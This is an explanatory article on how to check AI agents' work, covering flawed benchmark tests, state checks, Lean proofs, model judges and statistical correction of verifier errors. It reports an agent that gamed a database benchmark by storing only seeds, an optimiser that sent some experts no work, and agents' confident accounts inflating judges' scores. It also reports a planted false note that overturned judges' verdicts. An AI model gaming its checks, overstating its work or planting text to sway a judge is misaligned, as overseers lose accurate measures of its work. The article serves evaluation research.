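*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had already reported lenient tests the day after OpenAI first recommended the benchmark. Its audit of 100 random tasks drew on Claude's analysis. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address, so they don't check this. In another, the tests require a wrong answer. The project had mistakenly made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark copied the tests from before the developers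 noticed. A correct patch fails because the tests expect "false" for whether 3 is missing from a list containing 5, 3.14159 and 4.

Datacurve estimated how often the tests in SWE-bench Pro and in its own benchmark, DeepSWE, misjudge patches. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the company drew 30 tasks at random and had an AI judge decide whether each agent's patch solved the problem. SWE-bench Pro's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time, though Datacurve gives 8% and 25%. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%. The exact numbers may be unreliable, because Datacurve was promoting a competing benchmark and treated the AI judge's verdicts as ground truth. It is still plausible that DeepSWE's tests make fewer errors, because Epoch AI describes them as written by hand to test observable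 behaviour and not a specific implementation.

### Comparing states and recomputing results

A state check inspects what the agent left behind, such as rows in a database, files on a disk or a payment at the dummy bank. It catches an agent that reports work it never did. But it covers only the places its author listed, so a check on the ledger would pass a run in which the agent also emailed one supplier's bank details to another. It also doesn't show how the agent reached that state, so it would not detect if the agent overrode a fraud hold.

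A state check can require the whole database to match a stored copy, but then a correct run fails if the agent words a note differently. It usually works better to compare the fields that matter and separately check that the agent changed nothing else.

A check can also recompute a result from the submitted work instead of relying on the agent's figure. If the agent reports two factors of a large number, the check multiplies them. If it reports that its program is faster, the check runs the program and times it. The agent can't misreport the result, but recomputing tends to pass work that gets an accurate result in the wrong way. For example, a program may be fast only on the inputs the check happens to use, or because it skips something that nobody thought to require.

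### A database that stored nothing

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case of this kind, a system in which AI agents write a key-value store. This simple database saves a value under a name, or key, and returns it on request. In each round, the evaluation code checked that the store returned the right values and measured its speed. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed rose roughly sixfold.

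A human reviewer was surprised by the jump and read the code. The agent had noticed that the benchmark generated each value by a fixed rule from the key and a small seed, so its store kept only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on each read. Every answer was correct and the speed was real, but the store would have lost any data a customer put in it.

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), from the same Berkeley group, uses this case to separate two gaps. The requirement gap is between what people want and what they write down. Nobody had written that the store must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The second gap is between the conditions in the test and those in real use, such as the difference here between predictable test values and real customers' data. The paper calls this the "model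 gap", but "model" there means the assumed environment, not an AI model, so "test-conditions gap" is clearer here.

The two gaps are hard to separate in this example. The store already had to return the last value written to each key, and if the values had been unpredictable, it could have done so only by storing them. So changing the test data alone would probably have exposed the shortcut. Liu and colleagues recommend using values that contain randomness hidden from the agent and adding tests such as restarting the store.

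A cleaner example of the requirement gap involves an AI model made up of many specialised parts, called experts. An optimiser that had to balance the work among them improved its score by sending some experts no work. More realistic test traffic would not have helped, because nobody had required every expert to do some work.

Krentsel and colleagues also describe an evaluation gap, in which a check passes code that breaks a written requirement under the assumed conditions, often because the tests don't cover every case. Checking every case can close this gap. A test can try all 65,536 pairs of inputs to a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers, and for larger programs a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. Neither method shows that the requirements were right or that the assumed conditions were realistic. The paper argues that in an open, changing world nobody can certify that those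 other two gaps are closed, though people can keep narrowing them.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved. If Lean accepts a proof that adds no axioms and has no gaps marked with the keyword `sorry`, the theorem holds exactly as stated, barring a bug in the kernel. As a verifier, Lean therefore errs mostly by being too strict, since it rejects a proof with a small gap that any mathematician could fill.

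The larger danger is proving a theorem other than the one intended. Suppose the invented invoice firm wants a proof that its agent never overdraws the account, and a programmer writes the theorem "the balance minus the payment is at least zero". If the amounts are natural numbers, Lean will accept a proof for any payment, because its subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero (5 − 8 = 0). The proof is valid, but the agent can still overdraw the account. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is just as useless, because anything can be proved from them.

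One of the best-known machine-checked proofs of 2026 shows what a check in Lean does and doesn't establish. OpenAI proved that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can blow up in finite time, and published both a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the two and finds that they differ in places.

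One difference is in Lemma 8.6, which bounds the derivatives of a function that solves a simpler equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem uses m + 5. The written argument treats the solution as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k, and counts powers of the frequency |k|:

- Solving the equation can multiply the size of a wave by about |k|.
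- Taking m derivatives multiplies it by up to |k|^m.
- Having m + 4 derivatives of the input divides it by |k|^(m+4).

That leaves |k|^(−3). In two dimensions there are roughly r waves with frequency near r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × r^(−3) = 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a general-purpose bound with the power −4 instead, so it needs one more derivative.

The Lean lemma assumes more than the written one, so it is weaker. It was strong enough for the formal proof, but Lean never checked the bound in the paper. The Lean and written proofs also differ in a later estimate, both in the bound and in the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they do not say that the written proof is wrong. They object to treating the code as a check of the written argument.

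A school-level example illustrates the problem. ChatGPT was given a true statement about a cubic polynomial, along with a faulty proof that factorised the polynomial wrongly, and asked to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted even though the original proof was wrong.

A reader who wants to know whether the theorem is true can skip the proof and read the statement and every definition it depends on. For Navier–Stokes, that includes checking whether the equations in Lean are the standard ones and how the code defines a smooth flow and a blow-up. This is far less reading than the proof, but the reader has to understand both the mathematics and Lean. Anyone who wants to use a lemma from the paper still has to check the written argument for it.

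Software can help check whether a formal statement matches the original. Krentsel and colleagues mention research on translating a statement into formal language several times, independently, and testing whether the versions are logically equivalent. This test would miss a misreading common to all the translations. Bastounis and colleagues argue that faithfully translating mathematical text in general is harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. This does not stop a mathematician from checking the translation of a particular theorem.

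### Three checks for the invoice agent

The invented firm has no formal theorem to prove, but it can combine the other methods. Suppose it tests the agent with a dummy bank and applies three checks to every payment:

1. **Match:** The amount equals the invoice total and is no more than what remains unpaid on the order. The account number is the one on file for that supplier.
2. **State:** The bank shows exactly one payment for the invoice, the ledger has one matching entry, and no other entry has changed.
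3. **Recompute:** The quantities multiplied by the unit prices add up to the invoice total. The payment history contains no earlier payment to that supplier for the same invoice number.

The firm orders 200 boxes of paper for €4,800, to arrive in two deliveries of 100. The first delivery comes with invoice 1047, and the agent correctly pays €2,400. Two weeks later, the supplier's office sends a scanned copy of the same invoice as a reminder, because it hasn't yet recorded the payment. The scan is blurred, so the agent misreads the invoice number as 1041 and pays another €2,400.

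This payment passes all three checks, even though the firm has now paid twice for the first delivery and the second delivery hasn't arrived. The amount matches the invoice, €2,400 was still unpaid on the order, and the money went to the right account. The bank and the ledger each show one payment for invoice 1041. The lines add up, and the history contains no earlier invoice 1041.

Both gaps contributed. The firm wanted to pay only for goods it had received, but none of the checks looks for a delivery note. It had also tested the checks on clean, typed invoices, so nobody noticed that the search for duplicates relies on the agent's own reading of the invoice number. If the firm had asked an AI system to turn its payment policy into checks, it could have followed the advice in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) to have the AI list the assumptions it added and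 an expert confirm the resulting rules.

Requiring an unused delivery note for each payment would have stopped this payment. The firm could also hold any second payment of the same amount to the same supplier within 60 days. That rule needs no delivery records and works even when the agent misreads the invoice number, but it would hold the correct €2,400 payment when the second delivery arrives.

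## Using a model as the judge: rubrics, evidence and independence

Code can compare amounts and account numbers, but it can't check whether an email from the invented invoice agent gives a supplier the real reason for a rejected payment, because a correct reason can be expressed in many ways. Code is also poorly suited to tasks that an agent can complete in several acceptable ways. Someone has to read those runs, and when there are too many for people to read, evaluators use a model judge.

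*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared coded rules and model judges with expert labels on 1,302 runs by web agents. The benchmarks' coded rules passed only 56% of the runs that experts counted as successes. One rule required the answer "Acadia National Park" and failed an agent that put the name in a full sentence. The most precise of 12 model judges, built on GPT-4o, passed 83% of the successes, but experts agreed with only 70% of its passes, compared with 84% of the rules' passes.

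Errors in either direction can change which agent looks better. On one of the five benchmarks, experts put the success rate of a GPT-4o agent at 42% and that of a Qwen2.5-VL agent at 33%. The rules gave 26% and 29%, and the GPT-4o judge gave 50% and 53%, so both methods ranked the weaker agent first. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones are better, but one mistake is still relevant. A judge accepted an agent's statement that it had opened the right product page when it had opened the wrong one.

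### What the judge reads

That judge had no screenshot to check the claim against. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) measured how much missing evidence matters by showing judges the same answers with and without the source material. In one example, an AI assistant wrote that its sources gave no price for adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong in three attempts. When it also saw the sources, it found the price range that the assistant had missed.

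Three model judges assessed one set of labelled claims with and without the source. Without the source, they scored 56.5% to 58.7% on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone. Guessing would score 50%. With the source, they scored 77.5% to 79.5%. The judges' prices differed by a factor of 10 or more, so paying for a better judge improved accuracy far less than supplying the source.

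Judges given only the most relevant 11% of the source kept 98% of their ability to find errors, and they missed slightly more errors when the source was placed among ten irrelevant documents. These were short text tasks, and only 32 of the researchers' 81 predictions met the targets set in advance, so the exact figures may not carry over to agents. Lù and colleagues did see a similar small effect with web agents, where one judge's precision fell from 64.5% to 62.1% when it received a text description of the page's structure as well as a screenshot.

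Sometimes the judge should also see no more than the agent did. In *TeleMedBench* (2026), a test of AI doctors, judges receive only the facts the doctor obtained, not documents it never opened. That makes sense for judging whether the doctor reasoned well from what it knew, but a judge needs the full record to determine whether the patient got the right diagnosis.

### Checking one requirement at a time

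A judge can give one overall verdict or work through a rubric, a list of criteria written for the task, each worth points. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on single criteria, using 2,458 human-labelled cases. In one case, a user asked a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent rightly refused, but revealed a hidden instruction in doing so. The criterion was about keeping that instruction private, but the judge passed the agent for protecting the key.

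The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on research reports averaging about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On coding runs averaging 49,000 tokens, a different model did best, with 89.4%. Human annotators' first labels, compared with the final agreed labels, scored 94.5% on the reports and 90.5% on the coding runs, so the best judges were about as accurate as a trained annotator. Other strong models had marked weaknesses. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86% on whether coding agents had done the task but 72% on whether they had used their tools properly.

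These results depend on a sound rubric. Peng and colleagues had removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, such as one that required the "most up-to-date" information without specifying a date. An evaluator who has a model write a new rubric for every task needs another way to catch bad criteria.

### Inside Microsoft's Universal Verifier

The Universal Verifier judges agents that carry out tasks on websites, using rubrics it writes itself. Researchers at Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase published it in April 2026. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) attribute about half of its improvement during development to better rubrics, though they call this estimate anecdotal.

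The verifier writes the rubric from the task alone, before it sees the run. An early version wrote and scored the rubric in one step, and it tended to choose criteria that the agent had already met. Rubrics also often included phantom criteria, which are requirements that the user never stated. For a task about finding a concert and songs by the performers, an old rubric also included ticket information and web links. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed, but without the phantom criteria it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

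Criteria can also overlap, so that an agent loses points several times for one mistake. In one task, an agent had to find the longest surname among the members of two boy bands and report that member's net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, which is longer. It lost points for choosing the wrong man, but not again for looking up that man's net worth. The user still got the wrong answer, which is one reason to judge the outcome separately.

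To handle long runs, the verifier next has a model rate how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps only the few most relevant ones per criterion for closer analysis. This avoids putting every screenshot into one prompt, and also avoids looking only at the end of the run, where an earlier mistake may no longer be visible. However, the method needs many model calls. A run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took more than 60.

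The verifier then scores the rubric twice, first from the agent's written record and then with the screenshots, which take precedence when the two conflict. In one run, an agent reported that an image-captioning model improved a benchmark score by 6.2%, but the screenshot of the paper's abstract showed 2.8%.

Some criteria apply only if a condition holds, and nobody knows whether it does until the agent has tried the task. The verifier marks these as conditional and leaves them out of the calculation if the condition turns out to be false:

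process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria

In one example, the user asked what a window seat would cost on direct AirAsia flights from Singapore to Langkawi on given dates, and asked to be told if there were no such flights.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Run the right flight search | 2 of 2 |
| Establish whether direct flights exist | 7 of 7 |
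| Report the seat price (only if they do) | 1 of 4 |

Direct flights existed, so the score was 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been none, the last criterion would not have counted, and the same work on the first two would have scored 9/9. The researchers count 0.8 or more as a process success, so this run narrowly missed. The score also depends heavily on the weights. Under these weights, the agent earned 77% of the points despite doing badly on the one thing the user wanted to know.

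The process score is meant to measure how well the agent worked under the circumstances. The agent loses points for avoidable failures, such as choosing the wrong product or giving up after one attempt, but not for a login wall or an out-of-stock item. The outcome verdict is a separate yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. If the bank's website is down and the hypothetical invoice agent reports this and stops, it earns full process credit but fails on outcome because the supplier is still unpaid. The two measures can differ widely. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, an agent running GPT-5 passed on process in 63.5% of runs and on outcome in 39.9%.

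Another pass checks for unrequested side effects, since a rubric can't list everything an agent might do. One agent, asked only to compare shipping costs for a car part, also put the part in the shopping cart. Side effects lower the process score depending on how serious they are, and they almost always cause the outcome to be scored as a failure. In principle, the same pass could check for harm to outsiders, such as an email that reveals another supplier's bank details.

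### How often it agreed with people

Rosset and colleagues compared the Universal Verifier with two older judges. The judge from WebVoyager, a web-agent benchmark, reads the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the list of actions. WebJudge reads the list of actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer. All three judged 140 runs labelled by Microsoft's annotators and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The table gives the results for outcome verdicts.

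| Judge and its model | 140 runs: false positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa | 106 runs: false positive rate | False negative rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
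| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 judges from nine providers, warns that developers usually validate judges by raw agreement rather than by a chance-corrected measure such as kappa.

The Universal Verifier rarely passed a failed run, but it rejected nearly a third of the successful ones. If the invented firm's judge were that strict, the clerk would spend much of the day rechecking good work. Part of this strictness comes from the choice of model. On the 140 runs, the verifier rejected 21% of successes and passed 5% of failures when it used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5.2, and its kappa was slightly higher.

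Running the older judges on GPT-5.2 made them stricter, but they still did not match the Universal Verifier, and WebJudge's kappa fell on the 140 runs. Rosset and colleagues conclude that their verifier's advantage comes from its design and not its model. The design clearly helps, but the verifier's near-zero rate of passing failed runs also depends on the model, because the rate was 36% when it ran on GPT-4o.

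The 140 runs also favor the verifier, because the researchers used them to develop it. The 106 runs are a better test, but the verifier may have influenced their labels. At least two annotators judged each run, then read the verifier's verdict and reasons and could change their minds. The table uses the revised labels. Against the original labels, the verifier's kappa was 0.39, and it rejected 62% of the runs that people had counted as successes. The kappa between annotators was 0.57 before they saw the verdict and 0.53 afterwards. The paper's claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other therefore holds only for the revised labels. Those labels may also have disadvantaged the older judges, whose reasons the annotators never read.

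The annotators changed 34 of their outcome judgements (16.6%), 31 of them from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Many of the changes were probably real corrections. One annotator had approved the used Porsche that an agent picked as the cheapest, then changed the judgement when the verifier identified a cheaper one on the screen. But Jain and colleagues found that an AI's reasoning also misled raters when it was wrong, and nobody tested how many deliberately wrong verdicts these annotators would accept.

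Some disagreements are about how strict to be. A Microsoft expert rechecked 30 runs that AgentRewardBench's experts had labelled successful and rejected 8 of them. In one rejected run, the task was to open an item showing a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose a screenshot from a phone.

The researchers also had an AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.6, try to design the verifier. It received the design principles and the existing code, but none of the roughly 2,000 lines of prompts. In about a day it reached a kappa of around 0.55, while a human expert had reached about 0.7 in three weeks. The agent mostly made small changes to address individual errors. The expert's biggest gains came from general rules, such as separating trivial faults from critical ones.

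The agent started from the expert's finished version and improved on it. Its most useful change was to show the outcome judge the rubric score and require a specific critical fault before the judge could fail a run with at least 95% of the points. But kappa varied between 0.64 and 0.71 when identical prompts were repeated, and the agent was tuning on the same 140 runs, so some of the improvement may be luck.

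### Judges that find the evidence and ignore it

A judge that can run code or query a database can still give a verdict that contradicts what it finds. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested four such judges by adding a false note to their prompts. The note claimed that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and found either that some requirements were unmet or that all were met, whichever contradicted the judge's usual verdict. It overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. In one case, the judge failed a run even after confirming that all 200 rows of a database had moved as requested.

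A panel of three AI models classified 67% and 75% of these reversals by the two Claude judges as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the two judges, was also on the panel, so it helped classify its own errors. The Claude judges also changed their verdicts more often in longer investigations. The paper presents this as evidence against telling judges to investigate more thoroughly, but the reason may be that difficult runs take longer to investigate and leave more room for doubt.

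A one-line warning not to defer to earlier verdicts cut the harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the share of wrong verdicts that a note corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. That loss is smaller than it looks, because only about a third of the helpful changes came from better investigation. A simple alternative, which Brown and colleagues did not test, is to have the judge record its verdict before it sees any others.

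The same kind of note had about half the effect when the researchers placed it in the middle of the agent's run. This suggests that text the agent writes, or copies from a web page, could also sway a judge. An agent's tone matters too. When an agent described its work confidently, judges in *Gaming the Judge* (2026) overestimated its success rate by about 20 percentage points, so judges need to check the agent's account against the screenshots.

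Length can mislead judges too. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for this by padding a good run with needless steps and checking whether the judge prefers the longer version. It also checks whether judges detect calls to nonexistent tools and wrong values passed to real ones.

One defence is to make the judge quote its evidence. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a judge may credit an agent with following a business rule only if it copies a supporting passage word for word from the agent's files. Ordinary code then searches the files and removes the credit if the passage isn't there. This catches invented quotations, but a real passage may still not support the verdict. The benchmark uses the judge only to diagnose failures and calculates its pass rates from programmatic checks.

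### When the judge shares the agent's blind spots

A judge may also favour work that resembles its own. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites experiments by Panickssery and colleagues in which models favoured text from related models even when people rated it no better.

Shared mistakes can produce a similar result even when the judge has no preference for familiar text. If the agent gives a wrong answer that the judge would also have given, the judge marks it correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the effect by using one model's answers to grade others. Judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, and underrated models that were more accurate. A weaker judge could therefore hide a new model's progress.

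Choosing a judge from another company helps only partly. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* summarises research on more than 350 models, which found that their errors overlapped substantially and that neither a different provider nor a different architecture guaranteed independent mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two tended to be wrong on the same cases. More expensive versions did not remove the overlap. Some of these shared errors may come from unstated conventions or disagreement among the human raters rather than from similar training, but the data can't show which.

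A panel of judges helps less when the judges make the same errors. Suppose three judges are each wrong on 10% of runs and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of runs (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). But if 5% of runs fool all three, and only the remaining errors are independent, the majority is wrong on nearly 6%. Even a unanimous verdict isn't proof that the judges are right. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when models consistently make the same error, there is no contradiction to detect.

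For some kinds of error, *TeleMedBench* requires a second judge, from a different model family, to confirm each error the first judge flags. This can remove false alarms, but a second judge that checks only flagged cases can't find errors the first one missed.

A judge can also share the agent's context and records. Shi and DiFranzo found a clearly independent validator in only 4 of 63 public documents on agent systems. They looked for a checker that was separate from the agent or used meaningfully different evidence, and did not count simply calling the same model again. Another 36 documents described some checking but did not make clear whether it was independent. Among the 46 research papers, 3 clearly described an independent validator. Even a human reviewer may not be independent if they read only the agent's summary.

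The invented firm's duplicate payment shows why the evidence can matter more than the choice of model. The agent misread invoice 1047 as 1041 on a blurred scan and paid it again. A judge that reads only the agent's log will see a normal payment for invoice 1041. If it reads the scan, it might catch the mistake, but it might also misread the same digit, whichever company made the judge. The warehouse's delivery records, which don't depend on the scan, show one delivery of 100 boxes. Comparing them with the two payments of €2,400 is enough for even a simple judge to flag the second payment.

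## Measuring the verifier's own errors and correcting the score

A verifier that makes mistakes can still produce a usable score if the evaluator knows its error rates. The invented invoice firm's verifier passes 30% of failed payments and fails 5% of successful ones. With these two rates, the evaluator can work out the agent's real success rate from the verifier's pass rate. The error rates come from runs that people have labelled, and they may not hold for another agent or another kind of task.

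### Labelling a sample of runs

The firm first draws 100 payments at random from all the runs it wants to score, including those the verifier passed. Two accountants label each payment separately, from the original records and without seeing the verifier's verdict, and a third settles any disagreement. It helps if the accountants practise first, as Rosset and colleagues' outside annotators did on ten runs with known answers. The firm should keep the first labels as well as the final ones, so it can report how often the accountants disagreed.

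Anyone who adjusts the verifier needs to use different labelled runs from those used to measure its errors. Arawjo (2026) warns in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that even glancing at the disagreements and changing the judge's prompt can fit the judge to those runs, making it look more accurate than it is.

The firm's sample contained only 20 failed payments, so the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from about 15% to 52%. The interval for the false negative rate, based on 80 successes, runs from about 2% to 12%. To estimate the false positive rate to within five percentage points, the firm would need about 320 failed payments, which at this success rate would require labelling about 1,600 payments in total.

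One round of labelling is rarely enough. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well a model judge, Mistral Large, could tell right from wrong in two smaller models' answers to the same exam questions. Fiedler used Youden's J, which is 1 minus the sum of the judge's two error rates. A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness has a J of 0. On maths, J was 0.40 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.52 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. On biology, it was 0.38 for Qwen but 0.09 for Gemma. An evaluator who had tested the judge only on maths, or only on Qwen, would have missed how badly it graded Gemma's biology answers.

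The firm therefore has to repeat the labelling for each agent and each type of invoice, and again whenever the agent or the verifier changes. Even changing the model inside the judge can shift the scores. *Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that builds coding benchmarks from a company's own code changes. On two of its benchmarks, a grader from a different model family ranked the agents in the same order but scored them about 11.5 points higher, so a pass mark chosen for one grader would not suit the other.

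### From the observed score to the true one

Call the agent's true success rate p. The verifier passes most of the successful runs, p(1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate. It also wrongly passes some of the failed ones, (1 − p)FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Together:

observed pass rate = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed pass rate − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

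In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

Suppose an agent truly succeeds on 30% of tasks, and three judges score it with the error rates that Rosset and colleagues measured on Microsoft's 140 web runs:

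| Judge | FPR | FNR | Observed pass rate | Denominator of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 54.3% | 0.31 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 35.5% | 0.45 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 21.1% | 0.67 |

Depending on the judge, the same agent appears to succeed on about 54%, 36% or 21% of tasks. The formula recovers a success rate of 30% each time. For the first judge, the calculation is (0.543 − 0.45) / 0.31.

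WebJudge's uncorrected score is the closest to the true success rate, but only because its false positives and false negatives nearly cancel out at this rate. If the agent's true success rate rose to 70%, WebJudge would report about 54%. Uncorrected scores also understate progress, because the verifier's errors shrink every difference, multiplying it by the correction's denominator. An improvement from 30% to 40% would raise the WebVoyager judge's score by only 3.1 points.

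The correction reverses this shrinkage by dividing by the same number, which also magnifies any mistake in the estimated error rates. If the evaluator's estimate of the false positive rate is five points too high, the corrected score falls from 30% to 24% with the Universal Verifier and from 30% to 17% with the WebVoyager judge. Other things being equal, halving the denominator doubles the width of the confidence interval. If the denominator is zero, the verifier passes good and bad runs equally often, and no formula can recover the success rate.

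### How a ranking can reverse

If a verifier has the same error rates for every agent, it narrows the gaps between their scores but keeps the order. If its error rates differ between agents, the order can reverse. Suppose agent A succeeds on 40% of tasks and agent B on 30%, but B's confident reports make the verifier more lenient. If the verifier has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 30% on A's work, and an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 10% on B's, the observed scores are 31% for A and 41% for B.

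Correcting each agent's score with that agent's own error rates restores the right order. Using A's rates for both agents makes the ranking mistake worse, because B's score rises to 55% while A's returns to 40%.

Fiedler found the same problem in real data. On the biology questions, Gemma was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that ruled out a Gemma lead. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

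A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can reverse their ranking even if it has no bias toward any of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider a judge that marks yes-or-no questions by comparing each answer with its own. If every model tested correctly answers all the questions the judge does, plus some the judge gets wrong, each extra correct answer contradicts the judge, so the best model gets the lowest score. They also show that a judge that agrees with the truth 90% of the time can still overrate one model by ten points and underrate another by ten, so it reliably orders only models that are more than 20 points apart.

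### Combining human labels with many verdicts

The firm has a few trustworthy labels and many verdicts from the verifier. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the labels alone give a noisy estimate, while the verdicts alone give a biased one. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines the two by using the labelled runs to estimate the verifier's average bias.

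In the labelled sample of 100 payments, the verifier passed 82 and the accountants passed 80, so the verifier's pass rate was two points too high. If it passes 84% of the month's 10,000 payments, basic PPI subtracts those two points and estimates 82%. A refinement called PPI++ gives the verdicts less weight when they track the labels less closely. It starts from the accountants' 80% and adds a fraction of the difference between the verifier's 84% for the month and its 82% on the sample. Here the fraction is about 70%, so the estimate is 81.4%.

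| Method | Estimate | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 human labels alone | 80% | 72–88% |
| Correction formula with 10,000 verdicts | 83% | 75–91% |
| PPI++ with 10,000 verdicts | 81% | 76–87% |

The 10,000 verdicts don't improve the corrected score in this example, because the error rates are still estimated from the same 100 labels. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues tested seven recent judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons, none was accurate enough to make the corrected score more precise than human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge.

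PPI++ does better here, making the 100 labels about as informative as 183. Arawjo gives a formula for estimating this gain in advance, where n is the number of labelled runs, N is the total number of runs and r is the correlation between human and judge scores:

effective labels = n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

Based on simulations, Arawjo recommends an r² of at least 0.4 and about 30 labels for each system or condition being compared. The judge adds almost nothing when r² is below about 0.2. The invoice verifier's r² is 0.46.

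More verdicts can't make up for a weak judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge agrees with the truth no more often than the agent succeeds, adding its verdicts helps at most as much as doubling the number of human labels. If the invoice agent reached a 95% success rate while the verifier still agreed with the accountants on 90% of payments, this limit would apply however many payments the verifier scored. The limit need not apply when checking the work is much easier than doing it, but in the paper's experiments the verdicts exceeded it only when leading models judged a much weaker one.

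The two methods also fail under different conditions. PPI requires the labelled runs to be a random sample of the runs being scored. The correction formula allows the success rate to change, so the firm could add extra failed payments to its labelled set, but the error rates must stay the same. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a version that lets those rates differ between parts of a test. If the firm can afford to label a random sample of each agent's runs, doing so and using PPI++ is usually the safer choice. Even so, PPI++ overestimated Gemma's lead on Fiedler's biology questions, at 14.9 points instead of 4.8, and its interval excluded the true value.

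A verifier that agrees well with people can still need correction. Arawjo had six models score 860 student essays on four topics and averaged their scores. The averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), although the human raters' scores did not (p = 0.47). The models' agreement with a human-labelled sample, a kappa of 0.66, would satisfy many reviewers. But the panel had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06, and with 860 essays these small biases looked like a real difference. PPI with 30 human labels per topic removed this false difference. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of labels, it reappeared in only 3.7% of them.

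### Scale AI's corrupted documents

Labelled runs contain only the mistakes that agents happened to make, so an evaluator can also plant a known mistake and see whether the verifier catches it. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests at Scale AI, which sells data for training and evaluating AI systems. The company drew the tasks from its own collection of office work in finance, law and engineering.

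The team used coding models to write 603 programmatic verifiers. All 603 gave full marks to the reference answers, a common test before release. The team then changed the single most important number in the finished document for each of 38 tasks. None of the 38 verifiers failed its corrupted document. Twenty-five still gave full marks. The other 13 marked the wrong number as an error, but it was one item among many in a weighted average, so the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%. All 38 documents would have passed with a pass mark of 0.8, which Rosset and colleagues use for their process score.

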